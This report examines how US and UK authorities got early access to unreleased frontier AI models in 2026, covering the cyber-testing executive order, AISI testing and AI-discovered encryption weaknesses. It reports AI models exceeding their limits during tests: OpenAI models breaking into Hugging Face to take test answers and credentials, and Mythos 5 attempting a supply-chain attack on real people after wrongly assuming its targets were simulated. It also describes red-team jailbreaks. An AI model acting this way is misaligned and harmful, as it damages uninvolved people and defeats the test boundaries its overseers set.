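The government also kept a second channel, through which it ran its own tests. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with the Commerce Department in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and specialists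 from other agencies could take part, in classified settings if necessary.

The government therefore had some access to unreleased models before the new order, but only to what five companies agreed to show it. Meta was not one of them. The Congressional Research Service also points out that the original agreements promised access to major new models around the time of their public release. That promise does not clearly cover a model with no release date.

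### What section 3 provides

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The text, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints in full, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a scheme with these parts:

1. A classified benchmark measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities, and officials set a threshold on it.
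2. The NSA's director decides which models pass the threshold and so count as covered frontier models, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and CISA.
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development would count.
4. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the date on which it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
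5. The developer and the government work together to choose the partners who get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

Developers' participation is voluntary at every step, and a final clause rules out reading the section as authority to require licensing or approval of new models.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that offers three days is still within the scheme. They are counted back from release to partners, which usually comes before public release. If a model moves quickly from training to partners, a full 30 days could start very early. Mythos Preview's partners had it for several weeks before the announcement on 7 April, and 30 days before they got it, Anthropic's own staff had probably not begun using it. But if a company doesn't plan to share a model with anyone, there is no date to count back from.

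Section 2 of the order covers how the government should respond to what it learns. It calls for the Treasury, with the NSA and CISA, to form a clearinghouse that would coordinate the search for software flaws, check the findings and decide which patches come first. It also tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate. These measures were sensible after a spring in which repairs had lagged far behind the discovery of flaws. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing budgets and that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget request.

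### Release restrictions in June and July

Officials started intervening in releases before the scheme existed. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it could not provide Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person, including its own foreign staff. *Under the Radar*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, says Lutnick had reportedly learned that users could get around the safeguards on the models' cyber abilities. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from everyone. Commerce allowed selected partners to use them again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5, the public version, on 30 June.

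Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute. Another department's order cut off that access ten days after the president had put the NSA's director in charge of judging such models. The episode also involved a different kind of surprise from the one the executive order was written to address. Fable 5 was already public, and officials were alarmed to learn that its safeguards could fail. Testers can look for such failures before release, but a large number of users trying to get round a safeguard will probably find some that the testers missed.

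Next, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Officials had already seen what the model could do. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source explained that the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI had planned an open launch but began a limited preview on 26 June instead. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

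Accounts differ on who chose the partners. Axios described them as "government-approved", while OpenAI announced only that it had shared their participation with the government. Officials may have picked the names, vetoed some or just read the list. The request gave other defenders about 12 days, which helped them only if the partners spent the time repairing software that others also depend on.

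### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework by the deadline (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026), but it would not publish the document. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Nearly everything known about it comes from people who attended a White House meeting on 4 August.

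Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reported that the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two criteria. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September, one industry source compared the definition to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". During the review, developers would store the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit their own employees' access. Officials from several agencies would examine it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.

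That last preference is defensible, because a half-finished model may behave quite differently from the final one and the government has few skilled testers to spare. But testing later gives the government less notice, especially of the period when a company's staff are using a powerful model with few safeguards. The limit on employees' access gives companies another reason to wait, since a developer that submits its best model early may have to work without it for a month.

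The framework excludes all open-weight models. This is odd if the aim is warning, because the weeks before a developer publishes the weights are the last chance to act on what a test finds. A voluntary American scheme could have done little about the Chinese models that dominate this category, but it could have covered open-weight models from American companies.

Which companies joined is harder to establish. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended the August meeting, and *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) adds Microsoft. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies present agreed to the arrangement. Later that month Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference, "We want access to all the models," but did not say which companies were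 taking part. Defense One cautioned that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully running or that any company had submitted a model through it.

### The case of the undisclosed model

The America First Policy Institute supports the order but argues that it misses the models that matter most, the unreleased ones that only a company's own staff use. The institute calls these undisclosed models. The 30-day window applies to models that a company plans to release, so a model kept for internal use could develop dangerous cyber abilities without the government knowing. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has never released a model.

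The June export controls had the same gap. According to a reportedly leaked copy, the letter to Anthropic named Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but did not mention successors. Some reports suggest that a successor finished training later that month. If so, Anthropic's foreign staff could have been barred from the older model but free to use a better one.

The institute's most persuasive worry is theft. A foreign intelligence service that stole an undisclosed model would have better tools for attack than American defenders had for defence, and the defenders might not know the tools existed. Its worry about misuse by employees is weaker, because it rests heavily on estimates of how many researchers are foreign nationals, and nationality is not evidence that anyone has misused a model. The claim that undisclosed models are entirely unknown to the government is also overstated. CAISI had tested some, Anthropic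 had briefed officials on Mythos Preview, and OpenAI had shown them GPT-5.6, although each of these companies could have chosen not to.

The institute offers three remedies:

1. Officials could read the existing framework broadly, so that developers would give them access as soon as a model equalled or beat the company's best on the classified benchmark, whatever its stage of development.
2. The president could make such access compulsory for the top companies.
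3. The president could require or invite regular reports, perhaps monthly, on the best undisclosed models, including their benchmark scores and the computing power spent on running them.

The first remedy uses the order's words about models "under development", but the August framework asked for models near release instead. Both access remedies also have a practical problem, because someone must run the classified benchmark to learn whether a model qualifies. The NSA would have to either share the benchmark with companies or get regular access to models before anyone knows whether they qualify. The second remedy would also need a legal basis, for which the 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act.

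Monthly reports look the most workable, with access reserved for models whose scores cause concern. They would restore much of the reporting that Trump abolished in 2025, with measured ability instead of computing power as the trigger.

### How far ahead are unreleased models?

In early 2026, by the institute's estimate, undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. The known intervals for particular models vary a good deal:

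| Model | Earliest known date inside the company | When outsiders got it | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | Announced December 2024 | April 2025 | About 4 months |
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview | Staff use from 24 February 2026 | Partners several weeks before 7 April; the public had Fable 5 by 12 June | Weeks for partners; at most 3½ months for the public |
| A model from the GPT-6 Astra family | In testing around July 2026 | OpenAI had released Astra by early September | Very roughly 2 months |
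| OpenAI's internal research model | In use by July 2026 | Never meant for release | No end date |

The first two rows come from the America First Policy Institute and Anthropic's own dates, and the third from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The third is the least certain because the model in testing may not have been the one OpenAI sold. The public knew of o3 during those four months but could not use it.

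These intervals measure how long models waited for release, whereas the institute estimated their lead over the public frontier. If a model waits four months but a competitor releases an equally good one after two, its lead lasted only two months. The longer waits therefore don't contradict the estimate. Two months seems a fair estimate of the typical lead, but not of the maximum.

A sudden jump in one ability may also barely show up in an average. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits. Two months' progress on Epoch AI's general index is just over two points, which seems too small to be a strategic surprise. A government reassured by a small average lead could miss a much larger lead in an ability that matters.

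If a lead does last 60 days and the government gets the model 30 days before release, the government is uninformed for the first 30 days. Learning of the model on the first day would double its notice to 60 days. That could be enough time for a repair that takes six weeks, but not for a slower defence such as a new vaccine.

### Rules on internal use elsewhere

The order's focus on release is not unusual. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) compared how four sets of rules, as of January 2026, treated AI systems that companies use only internally. They count a system as internally deployed if it already does useful work inside the company, not if it is still being built.

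| Rules | Do they cover internal use? | What the authorities learn |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Apparently, when a company puts a system into service for its own use; systems solely for scientific research are exempt | Detailed reports once a model reaches the market; mainly a general safety framework before that |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, but key terms such as "extensively" have no definition | Confidential risk summaries every quarter, without the underlying test data |
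| New York's RAISE Act | Much as in California, within New York | Similar summaries; developers must also register |
| Federal AI Risk Evaluation Act (a bill) | No enforcement unless the company releases the system | Code and weights on request, if officials know whom to ask |

A regulator can examine the fixed version of a product that a company sells, but internal systems change all the time as engineers retrain them, connect them to other systems and give them permission to alter code or start training runs. Under the European rules, the developer decides when a change is large enough to need a new assessment. Kwon and Casper also describe a circular problem. Regulators need to know that a system exists before they can demand information about it, but an internal system has no customers, reviews or complaints to alert them. They contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors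 work on site.

The state laws cover more of what happens inside companies than the federal order does, but they require reports only quarterly. Companies typically release a model two months after finishing it, so they could finish a model, use it internally and release it between one summary and the next. A monthly report would usually cover the model at least once before its release.

Wider coverage also creates uncertainty. Europe's exemption for scientific research makes sense for a university experiment, but much of what frontier developers do with their best models is research on AI. Lawyers could disagree about whether a model that writes half of a company's experiments is an object of research or a tool in daily use, and the model could be retired before they settle the question.

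### What a cyber benchmark can find

Even if the government saw every internal model, it would find mainly what it tested for, and the order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. CAISI's broader testing may find some capabilities that the benchmark omits, if the developer has signed an agreement.

Like one of Grabo's lists of indicators, the benchmark helps officials recognise only dangers they have already imagined. Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits was a by-product of general improvements, and similar improvements could produce an unexpected ability in a field where nobody has written a test.

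Keeping the benchmark secret stops developers from training on its questions, but it also prevents outside scientists from noticing what is missing. The America First Policy Institute suggests adding benchmarks for biological weapons and other dangers once those abilities become "sufficiently advanced", but someone would need a test to know when that had happened. It would be safer to build the tests first, even though some will detect nothing for years.

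### Harm before release

The order's timetable assumes that danger begins when a model leaves the company. In July 2026 that assumption failed. OpenAI models that the company was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They took the solutions to the test from its production database and stole cloud credentials. They also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services, by OpenAI's (2026) account. Fortune (2026) gives the dates of the attack, and the later notices and reports supply the rest:

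| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | The administration clears a broad launch of GPT-5.6 |
| 9 July | The break-in begins |
| 13 July | The break-in ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it without knowing who was responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly identifies its own models |
| 28 July | OpenAI explains that one of them was an internal prototype |

The authorities heard from the victim's side first. According to Paganini (2026), which summarizes reporting by Reuters, the FBI had been alerted and Hugging Face had contained the intrusion well before OpenAI noticed. OpenAI says its security team discovered the activity internally, which may also be true if the team discovered it late. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face that its models were responsible.

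Selected partners had been using one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, since 26 June. OpenAI first described the other as a more capable "pre-release" model, then clarified on 28 July that it was a research prototype the company had never intended to release. OpenAI's later report, quoted by CyberScoop, found that the prototype was the main driver of the break-in and that only a small number of staff had used it. OpenAI has since shut the prototype down, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it.

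The order's window would have covered neither model when the attack began. GPT-5.6 had already gone to partners, and the prototype had no release date to count back 30 days from. This is the strongest evidence for the America First Policy Institute's argument, although the harm came from an authorised test, not from the thieves and disloyal employees the institute was worried about.

No hostile actor had the capability in this case, so H in the earlier calculation of warning time becomes the first day of harm, 9 July. If officials learned which models were responsible only from OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, the lead time was minus 12 days, and a repair that takes 14 days would leave defenders exposed for 26 days. Officials may have learned privately a few days earlier, but either way they had no time to prepare.

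Officials with access to the prototype might have found that it was very good at hacking, which OpenAI already suspected and was trying to measure. To prevent the break-in, they would have had to question how OpenAI isolated its tests. Government testing carries the same risk. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its own cyber tests in July, according to Nolan. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards, which makes a test more informative but also more dangerous.

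Anthropic and Meta also disclosed breaches during testing that summer, so the Hugging Face breach was not an isolated case. Reporting such incidents quickly may matter more than adding days to a pre-release review. LawAI, which examines whether the Hugging Face breach triggered any existing duty to report, argues that mandatory reporting narrows the gap between what companies and governments know, especially when a company would rather stay silent. Axios reports that the August framework has no process for reporting incidents publicly and that state laws do not cover what happened at Hugging Face. The EU does require makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

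In September six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House commitment to independent audits and "robust internal controls". The commitment is "morally binding", according to the headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Audits could expose weak isolation before it does damage, provided that auditors examine research prototypes as well as products. Nolan relays that OpenAI researchers traced the behaviour behind the break-in to early May, about two months before it reached Hugging Face. A duty to report the early signs could have given officials notice whether or not OpenAI planned to release the model, but only if OpenAI had recognised those signs at the time.

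## The UK AI Security Institute and models built abroad

In June 2026 a letter from the US commerce secretary was enough to make Anthropic withdraw two models worldwide. The British government has no comparable power over the companies that build the best models. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it belongs to an American company, and nearly all the other leading developers are American or Chinese. Britain has still tested many American models before release because their developers agreed to it.

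### Testing by consent

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, established the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of the first international summit on AI safety. Its founding policy paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, described progress in AI as "impactful, rapid, and unpredictable". Now called the AI Security Institute, it is still a research organisation within that department. The institute says it tests leading systems before their public release and tells British and allied policymakers about new capabilities. This is close to what advocates of early government knowledge want, except that no statute obliges a developer to hand over a model. According to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, the Labour government elected in 2024 planned an AI bill that would also have put the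 institute at arm's length from ministers. The government has not introduced one.

In return for their consent, developers learn about flaws in their safeguards from the institute's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how one model refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture until the team's software had sent it thousands of automated prompts. It then produced a full recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. Developers can then use the team's findings to repair the safeguards before criminals discover the same methods.

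Some developers have shown the institute far more than they show customers. CyberScoop reports that in the summer of 2025 OpenAI gave the institute unpublished prototypes of its safeguards, models with no guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its monitoring models. A company might share less with a regulator that could fine it over the findings.

On 14 February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, saying it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyber attacks and crime. According to Invezz's *Lockstep with US?* (2025), the institute gained a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office. It also gained a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. eWeek read the change as a move towards business and American policy. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety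 Institute transition* objected that frontier models have security weaknesses that make them risky tools for defence.

The new name changed little for early warning. The institute had been testing models' hacking abilities since 2023 and continued with harder tests.

### What the tests found

AISI measures models' hacking ability in two ways. It gives them 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. It also runs cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to link many steps into a complete attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on hacking puzzles and a significant improvement on the longer simulations. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the institute's simulated attack on a company.

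OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was available by May, was the second, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4, OpenAI's previous model. The network had no active defences, so neither result shows that the models could break into a well-run bank. But the comparison is still useful. Jack Clark of Anthropic had guessed in April that rivals would need a few months to catch up. A body that tests every company's models can measure how close they are, which a briefing from one company can't show, and so better estimate when hostile actors will have something similar.

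The institute has also tried to forecast AI cyber capabilities, but its forecasts have quickly gone out of date. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of an expert's work, that the model completes with a given reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every eight months, which is almost threefold growth in a year. By February 2026 its estimate, at 80% reliability, was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The institute did not know whether this was a single jump or a new trend.

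Some of the institute's findings concern how models behave as well as what they can do. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated that no model in the institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. But in July 2026, during one of AISI's own cyber tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Such an attack slips harmful code into software that other people will install. The institute rebuilt the situation in simulation to find out why the model did this. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an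 attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

Officials could hardly have learned this from a company's briefing or from benchmark scores. But the institute's own testing had put outsiders at risk. In October the institute published an update on the security changes it had made to its tests and the work that remained.

### British warnings

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that helps organisations defend themselves, published an assessment of frontier AI on 30 March 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), an August paper from the University of Surrey, summarizes its findings. The best public models completed more than half of a simulated attack on a company, at about £65 an attempt, whereas the best models eighteen months earlier had made almost no progress. None completed the whole attack, and their attacks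 were noisy and fairly easy to detect.

Eight days later Anthropic announced a model that could finish such an attack. The NCSC's assessment was accurate about the models that anyone could buy, but defenders could take comfort from it only briefly. AISI probably already knew about the more capable model, since Anthropic had until then given it models before release.

In late June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint public warning about AI and cyber attacks. According to Axios, it read: "The timeline is not years, it is months." The agencies called for a "whole-of-society response" and told company boards to ensure their defences would work during a real incident. In Grabo's terms this was strategic warning, early enough for countermeasures but with no date or target. A director who read it would learn that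 time was short, but not which systems to repair first. The warning came about two weeks after the American export controls had barred citizens of the other four countries from Anthropic's best models.

*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the heads of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ privately warned British ministers that hostile states and terrorists could use AI to attack sensitive infrastructure. In October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was preparing changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would make operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related breaches. The government also planned to use frontier AI to protect its own departments. These measures are sensible, but they came six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so Britain's record on using early knowledge is not obviously better than America's.

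Butcher reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham pledged at the United Nations in September to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue common international safety standards. Such standards make sense for limits on dangerous AI, which Britain could not enforce alone. They are a less promising way to get early access to models, because even if every G20 member agreed on them, someone would still have to decide which models a company must show, to whom, and when.

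### Washington asks to go first

In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. Drawing on the Financial Times, Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the company had never before bypassed the institute (AISI) when releasing a model. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to other countries. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic, a statement that did not explain why the company had not submitted the model.

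Politico reporters Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge supplied the explanation on 24 September. They wrote that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, and the companies declined to comment.

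On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carries the Reuters account. Reuters received no immediate reply from Trump's representatives or the two companies. Butcher credits the reversal to lobbying by Narayan and says the restored access also covers Google DeepMind's models.

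| Model | Release in 2026 | What AISI received |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | Tested it in the week of release |
| Mythos 5.1 | Early September | No access before release |
| Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly withheld until US testing |
| Mythos 5.2 | November | Tested it, and Anthropic reported on the testing |

The third row comes from Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, and neither company had confirmed it. The last row comes from Anthropic's system card, as Mowshowitz (2026) describes it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. This row is the best public sign that British access resumed.

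The practical loss varied by model. Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models went on general release, so the institute's staff could have used the public versions, though not early or with refusals switched off. They had no access at all to Mythos 5.1, which was the more worrying model.

An ally loses a day of lead time for each day it waits for an American review. Suppose that British defenders need 150 days to prepare, and that hostile actors will have a similar model 160 days after the US government first sees it. If AISI gets the model on the same day as the Americans, Britain is ready with ten days to spare. If it has to wait 30 days, Britain is exposed for 20 days. The delay probably matters less for software that both countries use, since a repair to Windows or Firefox also protects British users. It matters more for systems found only in Britain, which American agencies have little reason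 to check.

Washington's reasoning has some merit. A government that finds a dangerous weakness will want to repair its own networks before more people learn of it, and every additional tester could leak it. But a hostile country could steal a model while an ally is still waiting for permission to test it. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that the AI companies' security would not prevent such a theft.

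The October reversal also does not give Britain the same access as the United States. The June executive order still lets developers offer the US government access to a covered model up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and no published rule sets AISI's place in the order of access.

### Options for a dependent ally

Parliament could give AISI a legal right to test models. The European Union already has one on paper. RUSI, the London defence think tank, explains in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office demand documents, evaluate general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations. RUSI prefers this published legal basis to the American arrangement, in which a classified threshold determines which models officials see first. It also worries more broadly that once governments treat access as a matter of national security,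 a few people settle the terms out of public view, and everyone outside the United States may be excluded.

A British law requiring access would help if a developer lost interest in cooperating, but much less if the American government forbade the developer to show a model to foreigners. The developer would then probably obey its own government and keep the model out of Britain. RUSI also notes that developers are reluctant to give the EU's office access because it is a regulator. A statute might therefore give AISI more reliable access to models but make developers less candid about them.

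Sharing among allies deals with the American veto more directly. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiated guarantees of access, noting that in June businesses and government users in allied countries lost Anthropic's models without warning or any contractual remedy. A useful guarantee would state how many days AISI must wait for a model after the Americans get it, and would protect AISI's access during an export dispute. In return, Britain can offer AISI's experienced testers and its good working relationship with its American counterpart, shown by their seven-day assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. No court could enforce such a guarantee against a president who changed his mind. Still, breaking a written commitment to an ally is more awkward than sending two companies a quiet request, and even that request lasted less than three weeks after it became public.

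Britain's remaining option is to build its own model. According to RUSI, a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK has announced what it calls the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that such projects are realistic for more than a handful of states. The cost of training a leading model grows two to three and a half times each year, and the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems. They think smaller countries can realistically control where models run and what data they use, and could pool resources with neighbours. A national model would be useful if an ally cut off the supply. It would be less useful as a source of warning because, as with any state programme, testing a British model does not show what an unreleased American one can do.

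Open-weight models are a cheaper safeguard against losing access, because nobody can switch off a copy that Britain already has. Testing them also shows defenders what attackers can download. However, they remain far behind the most capable closed models. In a test on 41 recent flaws in a browser component, the open-weight Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the most capable closed models did so on 20 of them on average. An institute that could test only open-weight models would have missed the capabilities it most needed to warn about.

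Of these options, a negotiated guarantee seems the most worthwhile way to get early warning, with a statute in reserve in case companies stop cooperating voluntarily. Both could take years to agree. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords, which British organisations can fix on their own in the meantime.

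## Encryption weaknesses found while testing unreleased models, 2026

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the American government, which in December urged the operators of its most sensitive networks to replace their encryption faster. The case fits the argument for early knowledge unusually well, because private laboratories knew first, outsiders could not have known, and replacing encryption takes years. But the NSA, which received the warning, breaks codes as well as protecting them, and it also asked the companies to stop looking for such weaknesses.

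### What the two statements disclose

In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) posted on 5 December, the companies say the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They say the weaknesses do not affect the government's new post-quantum standards, and they see no immediate threat to the public. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

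Three days earlier, the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had issued their own statement. According to the text on the NSA website, AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use, but these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". A separate NSA press release that day, excerpted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), called the discoveries and quantum computing together "a significant threat". Both descriptions can be true if the danger is real but some way off, but a hospital's IT manager could have drawn opposite conclusions from them.

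Neither statement named the weakened systems, so outsiders looked for clues in the NSA's technical guidance. The NSA told operators to find and remove several methods that are not approved for national security systems, including some that secure websites, sign software and protect cryptocurrencies. Matishak and Martin (2026) note in *Feds* that the guidance does not describe any of these methods as broken and accepts 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, inferred that the problem was probably 256-bit elliptic curves. These methods use points on a curve where Malcolm Williamson's method used powers of numbers, and they need much shorter keys than RSA. According to Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that one such curve, P-256, was broken. Matthew Prince, head of the internet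 company Cloudflare, who had received a private briefing, advised people to assume that RSA was affected too. No official has confirmed any of these claims.

Cryptographers call a system broken if any attack takes less work than its designers promised, even if nobody could carry it out. The best published attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A machine that performed a billion billion steps a second would need roughly 11 trillion years to finish it. A hypothetical attack of 2¹⁰⁰ steps would break the curve in this sense, but the machine would still need 40,000 years. For an attack of 2⁸⁰ steps, it would need two weeks. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. If they are right, the practical threat depends on how much computing power is enough,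 which the public doesn't know.

### When each side knew

The early part of the chronology depends on anonymous sources because the companies withhold the discovery dates. VandeHei dates the private talks between the administration and the companies to the summer. A Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), gives approximate dates for two of the pauses.

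| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2026 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14412 on moving to post-quantum encryption |
| Summer | Companies and officials begin private talks about AI's progress in the relevant mathematics |
| October | Anthropic suspends its cryptography research |
| November | Google's cryptography research comes to a near standstill |
| By 30 November | OpenAI pauses work on potential breakthroughs |
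| 2 December | The NSA, CISA and the White House issue their warning, and eight technology companies endorse it |
| 3 December | *The New York Times* reports that the NSA had asked for the pauses |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that they found weaknesses |
| First half of 2027 | Both companies aim to finish moving their own systems, with critical ones done earlier |

One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months to its pause by 6 December, so the pause probably began in the first half of October. If Anthropic stopped at the NSA's request, the agency knew enough to worry at least seven weeks before it warned the public. It may have known for much longer, but talks in the summer about faster progress don't prove that anyone had found these particular weaknesses by then.

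According to VandeHei, alarm inside the government led the NSA to publish its warning sooner than even the companies expected. Pimpale (2026) had also warned in September, in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, that AI might undermine the mathematics behind public-key encryption. The general danger was therefore publicly known, but officials had private evidence that it was now much closer.

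### The replacement standards

NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* defines the subject as a family of algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. The algorithms run on ordinary computers. In 2024 NIST, the US standards institute, published the two main standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Both are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

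A toy version shows the principle. Only remainders on division by 17 count. The recipient chooses two secret numbers, 2 and 5, and publishes two equations about them, each slightly wrong:

1. Three times the first number plus four times the second is 26, which leaves a remainder of 9. The recipient publishes 10.
2. Five times the first plus the second is 15. The recipient publishes 16.

A sender adds the equations together. In the combined equation, eight times the first number plus five times the second appears to equal 26, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 17. To send a 0, the sender transmits the 9. To send a 1, the sender adds 8, about half of 17, and transmits the new remainder, 0. In both cases, the sender also transmits the 8 and the 5 from the combined equation.

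The recipient knows the secret numbers, so they can calculate the true remainder, 7, and subtract it from the number that arrived. When 9 arrives, subtracting 7 leaves 2, which is close to 0, so the message is 0. When 0 arrives, subtracting 7 gives −7, which counts as 10 in this arithmetic. That is closer to 8 than to 0 or 17, so the message is 1. The errors are small enough that the recipient can still read the message, but they prevent an eavesdropper from finding the secret numbers with school algebra. Nobody knows a practical way to solve for hundreds of unknowns when every equation contains an error, even with a quantum computer.

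As with factoring, the problem is believed to be hard because people have tried to solve it and failed, and AI models are now being used to try too. On 30 November Anthropic published results on certain lattices that AI had found. The companies later described these results as unrelated to the secret weaknesses, but news coverage often conflated the two. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the NSA's advisory to the lattice papers and quoted Anthropic as "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers, found that the new attack would take more computation than attacks already known against ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

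The replacements still look like the right choice, but they can't be counted on to last forever. The NSA's advisory, as Otto describes it, tells organisations to list every public-key method they use, modernise the systems that issue and check keys, and decide what to do about equipment that can't be updated. This work also makes it easier for them to change their encryption the next time.

### Messages recorded today

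An adversary who can't read an encrypted message can still keep a copy. The NSA warned in its press release that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. If a spy service records a diplomat's cable in 2026 and learns to break its encryption in 2031, changing the encryption in 2028 won't protect that cable.

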